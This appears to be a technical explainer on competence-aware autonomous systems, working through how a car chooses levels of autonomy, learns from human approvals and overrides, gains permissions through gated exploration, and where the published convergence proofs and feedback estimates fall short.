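D must therefore exceed 15 at q = 0.5 and 23 at q = 0.9. The 13 is the cost of a refusal followed by human driving. The other term appears because asking costs 1 more than supervising on every attempt, even when the person would have accepted anyway. The more often the person agrees, the worse an override has to be to justify asking first. At q = 0.9, for example, the car asks ten times for each override it prevents. For a car in the oncoming lane, where a late takeover could cause a collision, D might well be in the hundreds.

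The comparison makes several simplifications:

- It uses the same q for approving a request and for not overriding. A person might approve a turn in principle and still grab the wheel halfway through. In the journal version that could happen even after an approval.
- It weights all the costs equally and leaves out any penalty for changing levels.
- It assumes the car ends up in the same place whichever level it uses, so that later costs cancel out.
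- It leaves out the manoeuvre's own cost, which is 10 for a turn. Read literally, the model would charge that cost for a refused attempt and again when the person drives, which makes verified autonomy look even worse.
- It rules out asking again. If the car could repeat the request with the same chance of success, verified autonomy would cost (5 − 3q)/q. It still wouldn't win, but at q = 0.7 it would come close, at 4.14 against 4.

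Unsupervised autonomy (l3) is missing from the table because the car doesn't yet have permission to use it. In this simulation it adds no cost and nobody overrides it, so the planner would choose it at every intersection if it could. This exposes a gap in the definition of competence. Taken literally, the formula searches all the levels, so it would return l3 even where the person objects to the manoeuvre. Basich and colleagues count human control as the correct answer in those places, and the formula gives that answer only if it searches just the levels the person would allow.

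They also report that neither verified nor supervised autonomy is ever the correct final level in their simulations. The simulated people follow fixed rules, so q is either 0 or 1, apart from some random noise. By the numbers above, human control is best when q is 0 and unsupervised autonomy is best when q is 1. The middle levels are therefore useful in these simulations mainly while the car is still learning which value applies.

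How likely a person must be to agree depends on what else the machine can do. In an example from Shekhar and colleagues, a robot can act alone for a value of about 120 or advise a short-sighted person, which is worth 132 if the person takes the advice and 16.6 if they don't. Advising is therefore better only if the person accepts at least 90% of the time, far above the 10% that justified supervision at the intersection. This threshold is only illustrative, because the calculation values accepted advice over a long horizon and rejected advice over the person's short one.

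### Taking another route

Because the planner chooses levels and routes together, it can also choose a route that avoids the need for help. Suppose a direct route passes through three busy intersections and a detour passes through five quiet ones. Crossing each intersection has a cost of 10 plus the lowest added cost among the permitted levels. The roads between intersections add the same cost to both routes.

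The simulated car begins with no information about how the person will respond, so it assumes q = 0.5 everywhere. Supervised autonomy then adds 6 at each intersection. The direct route totals 3 × 16 = 48 and the detour 5 × 16 = 80, so the car goes straight through town.

After some trips, the car learns that the person always takes over at the busy intersections and never at the quiet ones. Human control now has the lowest cost at busy intersections, so the direct route's total cost is 3 × 20 = 60. Supervision adds only 1 at each quiet intersection, so the detour's total is 5 × 11 = 55, and the car switches to it. If the car later gains permission to cross the quiet intersections unsupervised, the detour's total falls to 50.

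A two-stage planner would never find this. It would first pick the direct route, because that route has three crossings rather than five, and only then determine that the robot needs the person at all three.

Basich and colleagues saw the same kind of change on their simulated map of Amherst, Massachusetts. Over 100 trips, the car's routes shifted away from downtown and the university campus, which had many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads.

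The best action can also depend on how attentive the person is. In a grid-world test by Shekhar and colleagues, a robot advised a person standing above a bridge that was risky to cross but led to a large reward. The best advice was to cross if the person's attention was high, and to move left, away from the crossing, if it was medium or lower. The basic CAS would need attention as an extra feature to make this distinction.

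The planner doesn't account for the feedback the car loses by avoiding the busy intersections. If the supervisor has since become comfortable with those turns, the car can't learn this without that feedback, and it may keep taking the longer route.

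## Learning from approvals, refusals and takeovers

A CAS has to learn how a particular person will respond (the feedback profile, λ) and where their takeovers will leave the car (τ) while it operates, because its designers can't know either in advance. Basich and colleagues note that if the system knew both exactly from the start, only an ordinary planning problem would remain.

### From an interaction to an estimate

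Each time the car acts, it stores the situation, the action, the level and the signal. The signal is the label, and the car uses the other three to predict the label next time. An hour among parked trucks might produce these examples:

| Situation | Action | Level | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic, view blocked | Edge | l1 | Approval |
| Light traffic, view blocked | Edge | l2 | No feedback |
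| Heavy traffic, view blocked | Edge | l2 | Override |
| Heavy traffic, view blocked | Edge | l0 | No feedback |

"No feedback" appears twice, but it is evidence only at l2, where somebody watched the car edge out and let it continue. At l0 the person was driving, so no other label was possible. An empty car at l3 also produces "no feedback", which is just as uninformative there, so a designer should log whether anybody could have objected. Verified autonomy avoids the problem because Basich and colleagues assume that a request always gets an answer.

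The simplest estimate is a count. In the group's simulations, λ starts out uniform, with every possible signal equally likely. One way to combine that starting point with real data is to pretend that each signal has already occurred once. After k overrides in n supervised runs,

estimated override rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula adds 2 to the denominator, one imaginary run for each of l2's two possible signals. One override in ten runs therefore gives 2/12, or 17%, compared with a raw rate of 10%. The imaginary runs affect the estimate a lot at first and hardly at all after a few hundred real ones.

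A system that keeps a separate count for each combination of situation and action learns slowly, because an override at one crosswalk doesn't change its estimate for the next. The overtaking simulation has 150 such combinations, so even ten supervised runs of each would mean 1,500 runs. The group therefore used models in its experiments that generalise from one situation to similar ones.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (2021), used a generalised additive model with pairwise terms (GA2M) for a simulated campus delivery robot. A model of this type gives each feature of the situation a score, gives each pair of features a further score, and converts the total into a probability:

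log-odds of a signal = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b is a baseline, xᵢ is the value of feature i, and the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the baseline for crossing a street under supervision is −3, heavy traffic adds 2, poor visibility adds 1, and their combination adds another 1.5. The predicted chance of an override is then 5% on a quiet street with a clear view, 27% with heavy traffic alone, 12% with poor visibility alone, and 82% with both. Without the pairwise term, the last figure would be 50%. The group chose this model because it works well when there are few features and the interactions between pairs of them matter.

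The robot kept a separate dataset for each action, so that it wouldn't apply what it learned about one action to an unrelated one. This also prevented it from applying what it learned to related actions. A car built this way would have to learn about left turns and U-turns separately, even if its supervisor worries about the same things in both.

In the journal article, the group switched to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A forest handles combinations of three or more features easily, but it makes no allowance for overrides it hasn't seen. If its only data are five supervised runs without an override, it predicts an override rate of zero, while the count above gives 1/7. A designer who wants a more cautious estimate has to build that in, for example by mixing imaginary overrides into the training data.

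Whichever model the designer picks, it should describe one person. Basich and colleagues analysed overrides by two safety drivers on a prototype autonomous vehicle. One of the vehicle's eleven features correlated with fewer overrides of a certain type for the first driver (−0.15) and with more for the second (0.26). A single model fitted to both drivers would have hidden much of this difference.

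### Predicting where a takeover ends

The car can estimate τ in the same way, using the situation it is in when the person hands back control as the label. Suppose the person has taken control ten times while the car was edging out, completing the pass seven times and pulling back behind the truck three times. Raw counts then give a 70% chance that a takeover during Edge ends with the car past the truck. The other 30% matters because the car then faces the same truck again and may need help a second time.

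The car uses τ only to predict what the person will do. It doesn't copy their driving, so a supervisor who completes every pass well improves the car's predictions but doesn't change how the car itself passes.

One weakness is that the planning model applies the same τ to a planned handover at l0 and to an override at l2. Someone who has already been driving is probably more likely to finish the pass than someone who grabs the wheel because the car has alarmed them. If the car hands over often and the person rarely overrides it, most of its examples will come from planned handovers, and it will overestimate how often people finish the pass after an override. The group's simulations couldn't reveal this, because their simulated people always completed the manoeuvre. A designer could estimate τ separately for the two cases, though the estimate for overrides would rest on few examples.

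### How much a clean run proves

With a uniform prior, n supervised runs without an override give an estimated override rate of 1/(n + 2). That is a reasonable single estimate, but the true rate could be much higher. If the true rate is r, the chance that n independent runs all have no override is (1 − r)ⁿ. When this chance is below 5%, the runs rule out r with 95% confidence. Ruling out a 1% override rate this way takes 299 runs without an override.

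| Clean runs | Estimated override rate | Highest rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 45% |
| 19 | 4.8% | 15% |
| 98 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

After 98 clean runs, the estimated override rate is already 1%, but the supervisor's true rate could still be 3%. Ruling out a rate of r takes about 3/r clean runs, so ruling out one in a thousand takes about 3,000. A single override raises the number of runs needed to rule out a 1% rate from 299 to 473.

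The first two rows correspond to thresholds in the journal article. Its simulations replaced the human's consent to unsupervised driving with a requirement that the estimated chance of an override be below 15% for navigation and below 5% for overtaking. Under the counting formula, five clean runs would meet the first requirement and 19 would meet the second. The experiments used random forests, so the actual numbers of runs may have differed, but requiring an estimate below a threshold is clearly much weaker than requiring enough data to rule out a chance above it.

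Human error sets a minimum override rate. In the group's simulations, a person with 95% consistency gives the right signal 95% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the possible signals. At l2, half of those random picks are overrides, so this person overrides 2.5% of the actions they have no objection to. The car would then have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of completing 300 runs in a row without an override, however well it drove. At 80% consistency, the minimum rate is 10%. Setting the threshold below the minimum rate effectively prevents the car from reaching the higher level.

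People also change their minds, and an estimate based on a plain count adjusts slowly. If a nervous supervisor overrides the first 20 runs and none of the next 80, the estimated chance of an override is still 21/102, or 21%. It takes 399 clean runs in all to bring it below 5%. Basich and colleagues accept that early signals may be wrong, and expect their effect to fade once the person's behaviour settles. They suggest a training phase in which the person watches the machine work, and a standard set of criteria for giving feedback. Giving old examples less weight would also help, but the system would then need more new ones.

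These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble future runs. Three hundred passes of the same truck on the same dry afternoon are closer to one observation than to 300. A model that generalises can reach 300 much sooner by pooling runs from different streets, but only if the person treats those streets alike. The person may treat them differently because of a feature missing from the car's description. The rate also measures overrides rather than mistakes, and a run may have no overrides because the supervisor has stopped paying attention.

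### What the record leaves out

The car gets signals only at the levels it uses. From a hundred approvals at l1, it can learn that the person is willing to say yes, but it can't directly learn how often the same person would override at l2, because approval and "no feedback" are different labels. When a CAS first moves to a new level, its estimate for that level may be no better than the uniform starting guess.

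It also discards some signals that people give. In the journal article, the car recognises each signal only at the levels assigned to it. If a passenger shouts "no!" while the car edges out under supervision, the car ignores the shout because disapproval is assigned to l1. Unless the passenger also touches the controls, the car records no negative feedback for that run.

When a person overrides the system, the record doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. If the person brakes as the car edges out, nobody finds out whether the car would have completed the move safely. That information isn't needed to predict the next override, but it is needed to judge whether this one was necessary.

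Timing is probably the most serious gap. The learning rule attaches each signal to the action under way when the signal arrives, but people take time to react. Suppose the car edges out 100 times and then stops each time unless it is overridden first. The supervisor objects to 20 of the edges and none of the stops, but half of the overrides come one step late. The log then shows 10 overrides in 100 edges and 10 in the 90 stops that follow. The estimated override rate for edging is 10% when it should be 20%, and for stopping it is 11% when it should be zero. More data won't correct these estimates and will only make the car more certain of them.

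### Reacting to what the car is about to do

People also react early. A supervisor who sees a parked truck ahead may brake while the car is still cruising normally in its lane. The basic CAS would record this as an objection to cruising. The journal article left both early and late signals to future work.

*Learning Constraints on Autonomous Behavior from Proactive Feedback* (Basich, Mahmud and Zilberstein, 2023) addresses early takeovers, in which a person intervenes before the system does what they object to. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* describes such proactive feedback as depending on what the person infers the system will do in the near future. If someone brakes early because they expect the car to pull out and pass, the car can treat the braking as evidence about the pass without counting it against driving on the empty road beforehand. But the car then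 has to estimate what the person expected as well as what they wanted. If they wrongly expected it to pull out, they may have overridden a car that was about to stop anyway.

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, give an explicit formula for anticipation of this kind. Their setting is a machine that learns by trial and error while a teacher can stop it at any moment. The chance of a stop depends on all the danger that lies ahead:

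P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α · E[Σ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ)])

Here c is the danger of each future step, γ (between 0 and 1) determines how much distant danger counts, and α is the teacher's general caution. If α is 1 and the machine is certain to hit a single hazard with danger 1, a teacher with γ = 0.8 stops it with probability 63% at the hazard, 28% five steps before it and 10% ten steps before it. With γ = 0.98, the probabilities are 63%, 60% and 56%. A stop from the first teacher therefore suggests that the hazard is close, while a stop from the second gives little information about where it is.

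The learner infers from the stops which dangers would best explain them, and treats runs without a stop as evidence of safety. In a simulated arena with five hazards, a machine that had interacted with a teacher 100 times earned about five times the reward of the best machine trained without one. The teacher was a program that followed the same formula the learner assumed, so the test conditions were about as favourable as possible.

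Poletti and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of the machine and mark when they would stop it. They compared the answers for four of the videos with the formula's predictions for four values of γ. For three of those videos, at least one value gave a prediction close to the median human stopping time. This is encouraging, but a close match from at least one of four values doesn't show that any single value describes people in general.

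### Permission, constraint or skill

When the supervisor brakes as the car edges out, a CAS treats the braking as information about permission. It raises its estimate of how likely an override is for that action in that situation, and next time it may ask first or hand over control. If it does edge out again, it does so exactly as before. Other researchers have used the same kind of intervention to change where the machine may go or how it drives.

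Learning a constraint changes the first of these. Poletti and colleagues' machine would learn which places are dangerous and steer around them, whether or not anybody is watching. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) applies the idea to a controller that repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion ahead. When a user corrects the robot, it immediately updates the safety constraints in its planner. It needs only the direction of the correction, such as "left". A CAS that received the same correction would record an override but discard the direction.

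*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses a softer form of constraint, in which the robot learns penalties for side effects such as breaking a vase on its way to a goal. The robot converts approvals, corrections and several other kinds of feedback into common labels, and a random forest predicts labels for states the person never commented on. If the person also says how bad the effect is, the penalty is 5 for mild harm (the vase falls on carpet) and 10 for severe harm (it falls on a hard floor). A CAS's signals don't include this severity. Some of the method's other assumptions are bold. The robot initially assumes that nothing it does causes harm, whereas a CAS starts by assuming a 50% chance of an objection. After a correction, the robot treats every action except the person's own as unacceptable in that state. The method also assumes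 that feedback is immediate and accurate, so late or early reactions would mislead it as well.

The third use is to learn the skill itself. Chernova and Veloso's confidence-based autonomy does this through demonstrations, which show the robot what to do, whereas a refusal at l1 only rules out one action. Basich and colleagues also contrast their work with a 2020 system by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes that chooses between several automatic controllers and a human operator. One of the controllers learns from the operator's demonstrations, so the system should need the operator less over time. In that system, the chosen controller or the operator keeps control for a whole attempt at the task, whereas a CAS can change level at every step.

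By 2025, work on learning from interventions had moved towards modelling why people step in. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, criticises earlier methods for treating every intervention as the same penalty or as just another demonstration. MILE, a method from Bıyık's group, assumes that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and intervene if the difference is worth the bother. In simplified form,

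P(intervene) = Φ(gain − c)

where gain is how much better the person's own action would be, c is the cost of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If c is 1, the person steps in 98% of the time for a gain of 3, 50% for a gain of 1, and 16% for no gain at all. The robot adjusts its own behaviour, and its estimate of what the person expects from it, until the model fits both the interventions and the moments when the person could have intervened and didn't.

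This interpretation is more careful than a count because it takes silence to suggest only that the robot's action was good enough not to be worth correcting, not that it was good. A busy supervisor with c = 2 intervenes only 16% of the time when the gain is 1, so their silence is weaker evidence of a good action than silence from someone with nothing else to do. A CAS can predict the next override without this interpretation, but it would need something like it to judge how well the car is driving.

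| Approach | What the person gives | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| CAS | Approval, disapproval, override or no feedback | Permission: which level to use |
| Poletti and colleagues | A stop, or no stop | A constraint: which states are dangerous |
| *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* | The direction of a correction | A constraint on planned motion |
| Anand and Saisubramanian | Approvals, corrections and other formats | A constraint in the form of penalties |
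| Chernova and Veloso | Demonstrations on request | The skill |
| Rigter and colleagues | Demonstrations while in control | The skill, for one of several controllers |
| Bıyık's MILE | Interventions, and the lack of them | The skill |

A CAS that learns only whether it may act alone does not learn to act better. If a car pulls out too sharply around parked trucks and its supervisor overrides it 50 times, it learns to hand over control there, when a gentler turn of the wheel might have made the overrides unnecessary. The designer could use the same overrides to improve the driving, but Basich and colleagues expect a person's feedback to settle down only as long as the machine's underlying abilities stay fixed. Once the driving changes, the designer has to argue that the old clean runs still apply or start the count again, at 299 runs for each claim of a rate below 1%.

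## Gaining permission for more autonomy, and when learning converges

A long run of approvals changes how a CAS predicts its supervisor will respond, but doesn't expand what it is allowed to do. Its planner has to stay within the autonomy profile (κ), which only the human authority can extend. The system requests an extension through gated exploration. Exploration is the machine-learning term for trying options whose value is still uncertain, and it is gated because the person has to agree before the car tries a level that its profile rules out.

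### How gated exploration works

Basich and colleagues define the procedure for one action in one state at a time:

1. List the candidates, which are the permitted levels and any level adjacent to one of them.
2. Draw one candidate at random, favouring those with a low expected cost.
3. If the profile already permits that level, leave the profile alone.
4. If it doesn't, ask the human authority. Add the level if they agree, and change nothing if they refuse.
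5. Stop exploring once further feedback has little expected value. From then on, always use the permitted level with the lowest expected cost.

The draw in step 2 uses a softmax, a formula that turns costs into probabilities:

P(l′) = exp(−Q(l′)) / Σ exp(−Q(l″))

Q(l′) is the expected cost of taking the action at level l′, and the sum runs over the candidates. Each extra unit of cost divides a level's chance of being drawn by about 2.7. Costs that all the levels share cancel out, but the units matter. Measuring costs in cents instead of dollars would turn a difference of 1 into a difference of 100, and the car would almost always draw the candidate with the lowest expected cost.

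For the journal article's simulations, the group softened the draw. Each candidate has a potential between 0 and 1, which grows whenever the car doesn't pick it and returns to 0 when the car does. The car then draws from a softmax over the potentials. With three candidates, each has at least a 15% chance of being picked, however poor a choice it looks.

The 2020 version uses the draw differently, which matters for the proofs. In it, Basich and colleagues describe a variant of a standard rule under which a machine usually takes the option that looks best and sometimes tries another, so the car operates at the level it draws. The journal article's definition covers only the change to the profile.

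### A left turn, from verified to unsupervised

The intersection costs from the road-navigation simulation show how a car might gain permission for higher levels of autonomy. Suppose it starts with only l0 and l1 for left turns and estimates each level's acceptance rate separately, using the counting formula, which adds one imaginary signal of each kind.

| Record so far | Human control | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised | Chance of drawing the next level up |
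|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8.5 | 6 | not a candidate | 91% |
| 18 approvals in 20 requests | 10 | 3.8 | 6 | not a candidate | 10% |
| Also 20 supervised turns without an override | 10 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0 | 80% |

At the start, the car will probably ask for supervised turns before it has made any turns of its own. Suppose the person sensibly refuses, and the car keeps asking for approval before each turn. After 18 approvals, the estimated cost of asking for approval has fallen from 8.5 to 3.8, while the estimate for supervision, which the car hasn't tried, is still 6. The chance that the car requests supervision has therefore dropped from 91% to 10%. Success at one level makes the car less likely to ask for the next, which a designer surely wouldn't want. A model that treated approvals as evidence about future overrides would avoid this.

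Suppose the car eventually asks again and the person agrees. After twenty supervised turns without an override, the estimated cost falls to 1.5. Unsupervised turns are now a candidate and add no cost in this simulation, so the car will probably draw them next. In Basich and colleagues' own example of such a request, the car asks for l3 only by day, with clear visibility and sparse traffic. If the person agrees, the car makes these turns alone.

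The definition doesn't require a minimum record before a system requests more autonomy. The person has to decide how much evidence is enough, so a designer should at least show them the record with the request. Other schemes fix a minimum in advance. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for laboratories in which AI plans the experiments and machines carry them out, lets a system move from human monitoring to bounded autonomy only after a run of incident-free operations, "typically hundreds".

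### Staying within what the person would allow

The simplest of the framework's three main results concerns permissions. Let κᴴ(s, a) be the set of levels that the human authority would allow for action a in state s. A CAS is level-safe if, for every state and action, κ(s, a) contains only levels in κᴴ(s, a). Basich and colleagues prove that a CAS that starts level-safe stays level-safe if it changes its profile only through gated exploration.

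The profile stays level-safe because gated exploration adds a level only after the person agrees to it. If they agreed, the level was one they would allow, so it belongs to κᴴ. Any other level in the profile was there at the start, when the profile was already level-safe.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because "would allow" means "would allow with some probability above zero". Suppose a person opposes unsupervised turns but says yes to 1% of requests by mistake. By this definition, l3 is a level they would allow. The car may ask again after each refusal, and after 100 requests it has a 63% chance of having received a yes. Gated exploration has no way to remove that permission later. A designer could limit repeat requests, make permissions expire or let the person withdraw them. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for deployed robots, automatically lowers a grant of autonomy by one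 level when it fails its maintenance conditions.

The proof also assumes κᴴ is fixed. If a near miss makes the supervisor stricter, the profile may contain levels they would no longer allow, in which case the car is no longer level-safe.

Finally, each approval has to apply only to the state and action in the question. This could require many questions, at least 150 to raise every state and action in the overtaking simulation by one level. Letting one answer cover similar cases would reduce that number, but the car may then gain a level in a situation where the person would have refused it. In the 2020 overtaking experiment, Basich and colleagues restricted this generalisation. The car did not extend approval to edge out with an oncoming vehicle at one distance to other distances, though it did apply what it learned on one single-lane road to others.

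### Why the feedback estimate settles

The second result is that the car's estimates of how the person will respond converge to the true probabilities. The group assumed this in 2020, but the journal article derives it from the law of large numbers. If every signal is an independent draw from the same distribution, the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities.

Basich and colleagues define the end of learning using the expected value of sample information, which is how much better the car could expect to do if it received one more signal before choosing its level. The value is zero if no possible signal would change the choice. They call a system λ-stationary when this value is zero for every state and action, and they prove that a CAS converges to this condition as long as it keeps receiving signals about every case.

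The printed proof contains a mistake, which appears in both versions. Let U(l) be the value of using level l (a benefit, so higher is better) and λ(σ | l) the probability of signal σ at that level. Once the car knows the true probabilities, the second line of the calculation is

Σ max U(l) · λ(σ | l) − max U(l)

where the sum runs over signals and each maximum over levels. The third line is

Σ max U(l) · (1 − λ(σ | l))

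The third line doesn't follow from the second. If a single level is worth 10, and the person overrides 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing, the second line gives 9 + 1 − 10 = 0. The third gives 1 + 9 = 10, because it subtracts once for every signal and reverses the sign. The fourth line then moves the sum inside the brackets to get 10 × (1 − 1) = 0, a second mistake that cancels the first.

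The second line has a separate problem because it allows a different level for each signal. Suppose l1 and l2 are both worth 10 and the person always accepts. Approval arrives only at l1 and "no feedback" only at l2, so the line gives 10 + 10 − 10 = 10, when the result should be zero because the car has nothing left to learn. The formula should fix the level at which the car collects the signal before letting the car choose among all the levels. The signal probabilities then add up to 1, and the result is zero.

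The theorem's conclusion still holds, and a simpler argument supports it. Under the counting formula, a signal that follows n others moves the estimate by less than 1/(n + 3), which is under 0.1 percentage points after 1,000 signals. If the car can always finish its trip, expected costs are finite, and such a small change in the estimate barely changes the cost of any level. The most the car could gain by switching levels therefore also shrinks towards zero.

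This argument holds even if the person is inconsistent. If someone overrides a third of identical turns at random, the estimate settles at a third. But the signals must come from one fixed distribution, and people are rarely that steady. If a supervisor overrides 10% of turns in the morning and 2% when tired in the afternoon, the estimate will be about 6%, which doesn't match either period.

A bigger difficulty, at least for commercial products, is that software updates change the machine, and people's feedback may change with it. To address this, *ARC* limits a robot's autonomy according to how it learns. Its scale runs from A0 (remote control) to A5 (open autonomy). Robots with frozen software or reviewed updates can reach A4, those that learn on site can reach A3, and those that learn from a whole fleet can normally reach only A2.

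The condition that every case keeps receiving signals conflicts with good planning, since a car that learns to avoid busy intersections stops collecting signals there. If the car always drives the same route, it never visits some states. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees rely on trying everything, which is dangerous when the machine can't recover from some errors. A CAS reduces the danger by having a person approve or watch its first attempts, though this protection ends at l3.

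### Reaching the best level

The third result combines the other two. A system is level-optimal when it uses the level equal to its competence in every state. The theorem says that a CAS becomes level-optimal in the limit if no case is starved and if its best level is reachable, meaning that a chain of adjacent levels leads there from the starting profile and the person would allow every level in the chain. The proof has three steps:

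1. The feedback estimates settle, so the car can work out which level has the lowest expected cost.
2. At each step along the chain, the car has some chance of drawing the next level and the person has some chance of agreeing, so the car can reach the best level.
3. Once the profile includes the best level, the car chooses it, because its estimates are right and it always uses the cheapest permitted level.

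If the reachability condition fails, a car can remain level-safe forever without becoming level-optimal. For example, a busy supervisor might answer requests and be willing to let the car turn alone, but refuse to watch it. (This fits the 2020 version, in which approving a turn doesn't involve watching it.) A car that starts with l0 and l1 can request only l2, which this supervisor refuses, so it never gets to ask about l3. Even if the supervisor approves every turn, the car keeps incurring a cost of 2 per turn when it could incur none.

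Putting l2 in the starting profile would avoid the refusal but violate level-safety. The designer could instead leave l1 and l2 unranked relative to each other and place both just below l3, which makes l3 adjacent to l1. The car could then request l3 directly from l1, but it would have no supervised turns as evidence.

A more serious gap is that the proof needs data the car can't have. To know that l3 is its best level, the car needs the true override rate at l3, which it can observe only after receiving permission to use l3. In the 2020 sketch, the estimates converge first and the permissions follow, but a level that starts out forbidden must be permitted before its estimate can converge. The condition about starved cases doesn't help. If a case includes the level, the condition requires endless signals from levels the car may not use. If a case doesn't include the level, the car could satisfy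 the condition by collecting approvals at l1 forever, without learning how often the person would override at l2.

In practice the car has to extrapolate. In Basich and colleagues' example, the car expects l3 to be best because the chance of an override is very low, but l3 is still forbidden, so its evidence comes from lower levels. That seems a reasonable basis for asking permission to use l3, but it's still a guess, and if nobody is watching once the car operates at l3, it may never learn the actual chance of an override there.

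Reversing the order repairs much of the proof. Suppose the car has at least a 5% chance of drawing the next level in each round, and the person agrees at least 20% of the time. The car then has at least a 1% chance of gaining permission per round, and less than a 1% chance of still lacking it after 500 rounds. Every level in the chain therefore joins the profile eventually, and the car can then try it and its estimate can settle. Levels that the person would never allow need no estimate, because the car can never use them. But the repair works only if the car keeps exploring until it has all these permissions, and then uses the new levels often enough to learn about them.

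### When exploration stops too early

The value of another signal reaches zero only in the limit, so in the journal article the car stops exploring when this value falls below a small fixed number, z. The group argues that this happens after a finite time, but it can happen much too soon.

In the left-turn example, after the person has agreed to supervised turns but before the car has made one, the car estimates a cost of 3.8 for asking and 6 for supervision. One supervised turn without an override would lower the estimate for supervision to 4.3, and an override would raise it to 7.7. Asking has the lower estimated cost either way, so the value of one more signal is exactly zero, which is below any z. The car therefore stops exploring and keeps asking. If the person would accept 90% of turns at both levels, the true cost is 3.3 for asking and 2 for supervision, so the car incurs an extra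 cost of 1.3 on every later turn. Two supervised turns without an override would have lowered the estimate for supervision to 3.5, and the car would have chosen supervision.

This is a known weakness of looking one step ahead. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) describe it in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, first presented in 1991. In medical diagnosis systems, a pair of tests may be worth its cost even when neither test is worthwhile alone. Their remedy is to evaluate tests in groups when no single test is worthwhile. For the left turn, the uniform prior gives a one in three chance that two supervised turns both pass without an override. If they do, the car would save at least 0.27 on each later turn. The expected saving over 1,000 turns is therefore about 90, while the trial would cost about 2.5 more than asking. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968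 study in which looking one step ahead only slightly reduced the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, but a designer shouldn't rely on it to decide when a car has finished learning.

The economists Radner and Stiglitz pointed out a related problem in 1984. Information that barely changes a belief can be worthless, because it leaves the decision unchanged. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows that in any non-trivial decision, even a tiny amount of information has some value if it comes in the form best suited to that decision. A car can't choose the form of an override, but its designer could give it a better question to ask. Supervision is better than asking here if the person would let about three in four turns go ahead, so the car might ask them whether they would.

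A car that planned its experiments perfectly could still settle on the wrong level of autonomy if it gave later trips less weight than the next one. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) surveys a simpler problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown success rates. If the learner discounts future rewards, even the best strategy leaves some chance that it will never find out which option is better. Kelly showed in 1981 that a learner following the corresponding rule without discounting does find out.

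To keep the theorem's guarantee, a designer could replace the threshold with exploration that becomes rarer but never ends. For example, the car might explore with probability 1/n on the nth left turn. Learning would be very slow, because the car would explore only about 7 times in the first 1,000 turns and 14 times in the first million.

### Agreement in the limit, at no stated speed

With these repairs, the theorems still guarantee only that the car will end up at the lowest-cost level given how this person responds, even if the person misjudges what the car can do. If a supervisor never overrides the car and agrees to every request, the theorems imply that it will reach l3 no matter how well or badly it drives.

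The theorems also don't establish how quickly learning converges. The simulated systems needed only tens or hundreds of signals, but the proofs don't guarantee that a real system will need so few. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* extends the same guarantees to systems with several human operators, where not knowing the rate matters at least as much because someone has to decide how many operators to hire.

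Plaut and colleagues come closer to proving a rate, though for a different kind of learner. Their agent can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. Its environment has infinitely many states, and some mistakes are permanent. With their algorithm, both the number of questions and the regret (the total reward lost compared with a benchmark) grow more slowly than time, so the average of each per step falls towards zero. If the number of questions grew with the square root of time, for example, an agent that asked 100 in its first 10,000 steps would ask only 900 more in the next 990,000.

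## Finding the features the robot is missing

A CAS can learn a person's responses accurately and still gain little autonomy, because its description of the situation may omit what the person is responding to. Suppose a robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and its state records only whether a door is open or closed. Its supervisor always approves push doors and always refuses pull doors. The robot's model treats both kinds as closed doors, so the supervisor's answers look random. If half the doors are push doors, the estimated chance of approval settles at 50%.

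The missing feature may be unrelated to the robot's abilities. In an example from Basich and colleagues, other cars queue behind the autonomous car while it waits behind the parked truck. Waiting is safe and the queue doesn't change how the car should pass, so a designer has good reason to leave the queue out of the planning model. But the passenger may feel pressure from the drivers behind and take the wheel.

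### What two safety drivers responded to

The group saw signs of this problem in the two safety drivers' overrides of the prototype autonomous vehicle, which all involved braking or accelerating. For each driver, the group correlated each of the 11 features in the vehicle's model with each of three override signals. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

Basich and colleagues write that no correlation exceeds ±0.4, and take this as a sign that even experts struggle to list everything drivers respond to. Their table doesn't quite match this claim, because the first driver's strongest correlation is −0.399 but the second driver has correlations of −0.410 and −0.549. Two of the second driver's rows are also identical in every entry, which looks like a copying error. These slips don't weaken the conclusion much, since even a correlation of −0.549 accounts for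 only about 30% of the variation in that signal.

A bigger problem is that weak correlations don't prove a feature is missing. Suppose a driver overrides exactly when three yes-or-no features are all true, and each is independently true half the time. Together the three features predict overrides perfectly, yet each one correlates with overrides at only 0.38. A better test is how well a model that uses all the features together predicts the overrides.

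The table is stronger evidence that drivers differ, but one feature correlated with the first override signal about equally for these two drivers, at 0.375 and 0.384, so a model of a new driver could perhaps start from another driver's model.

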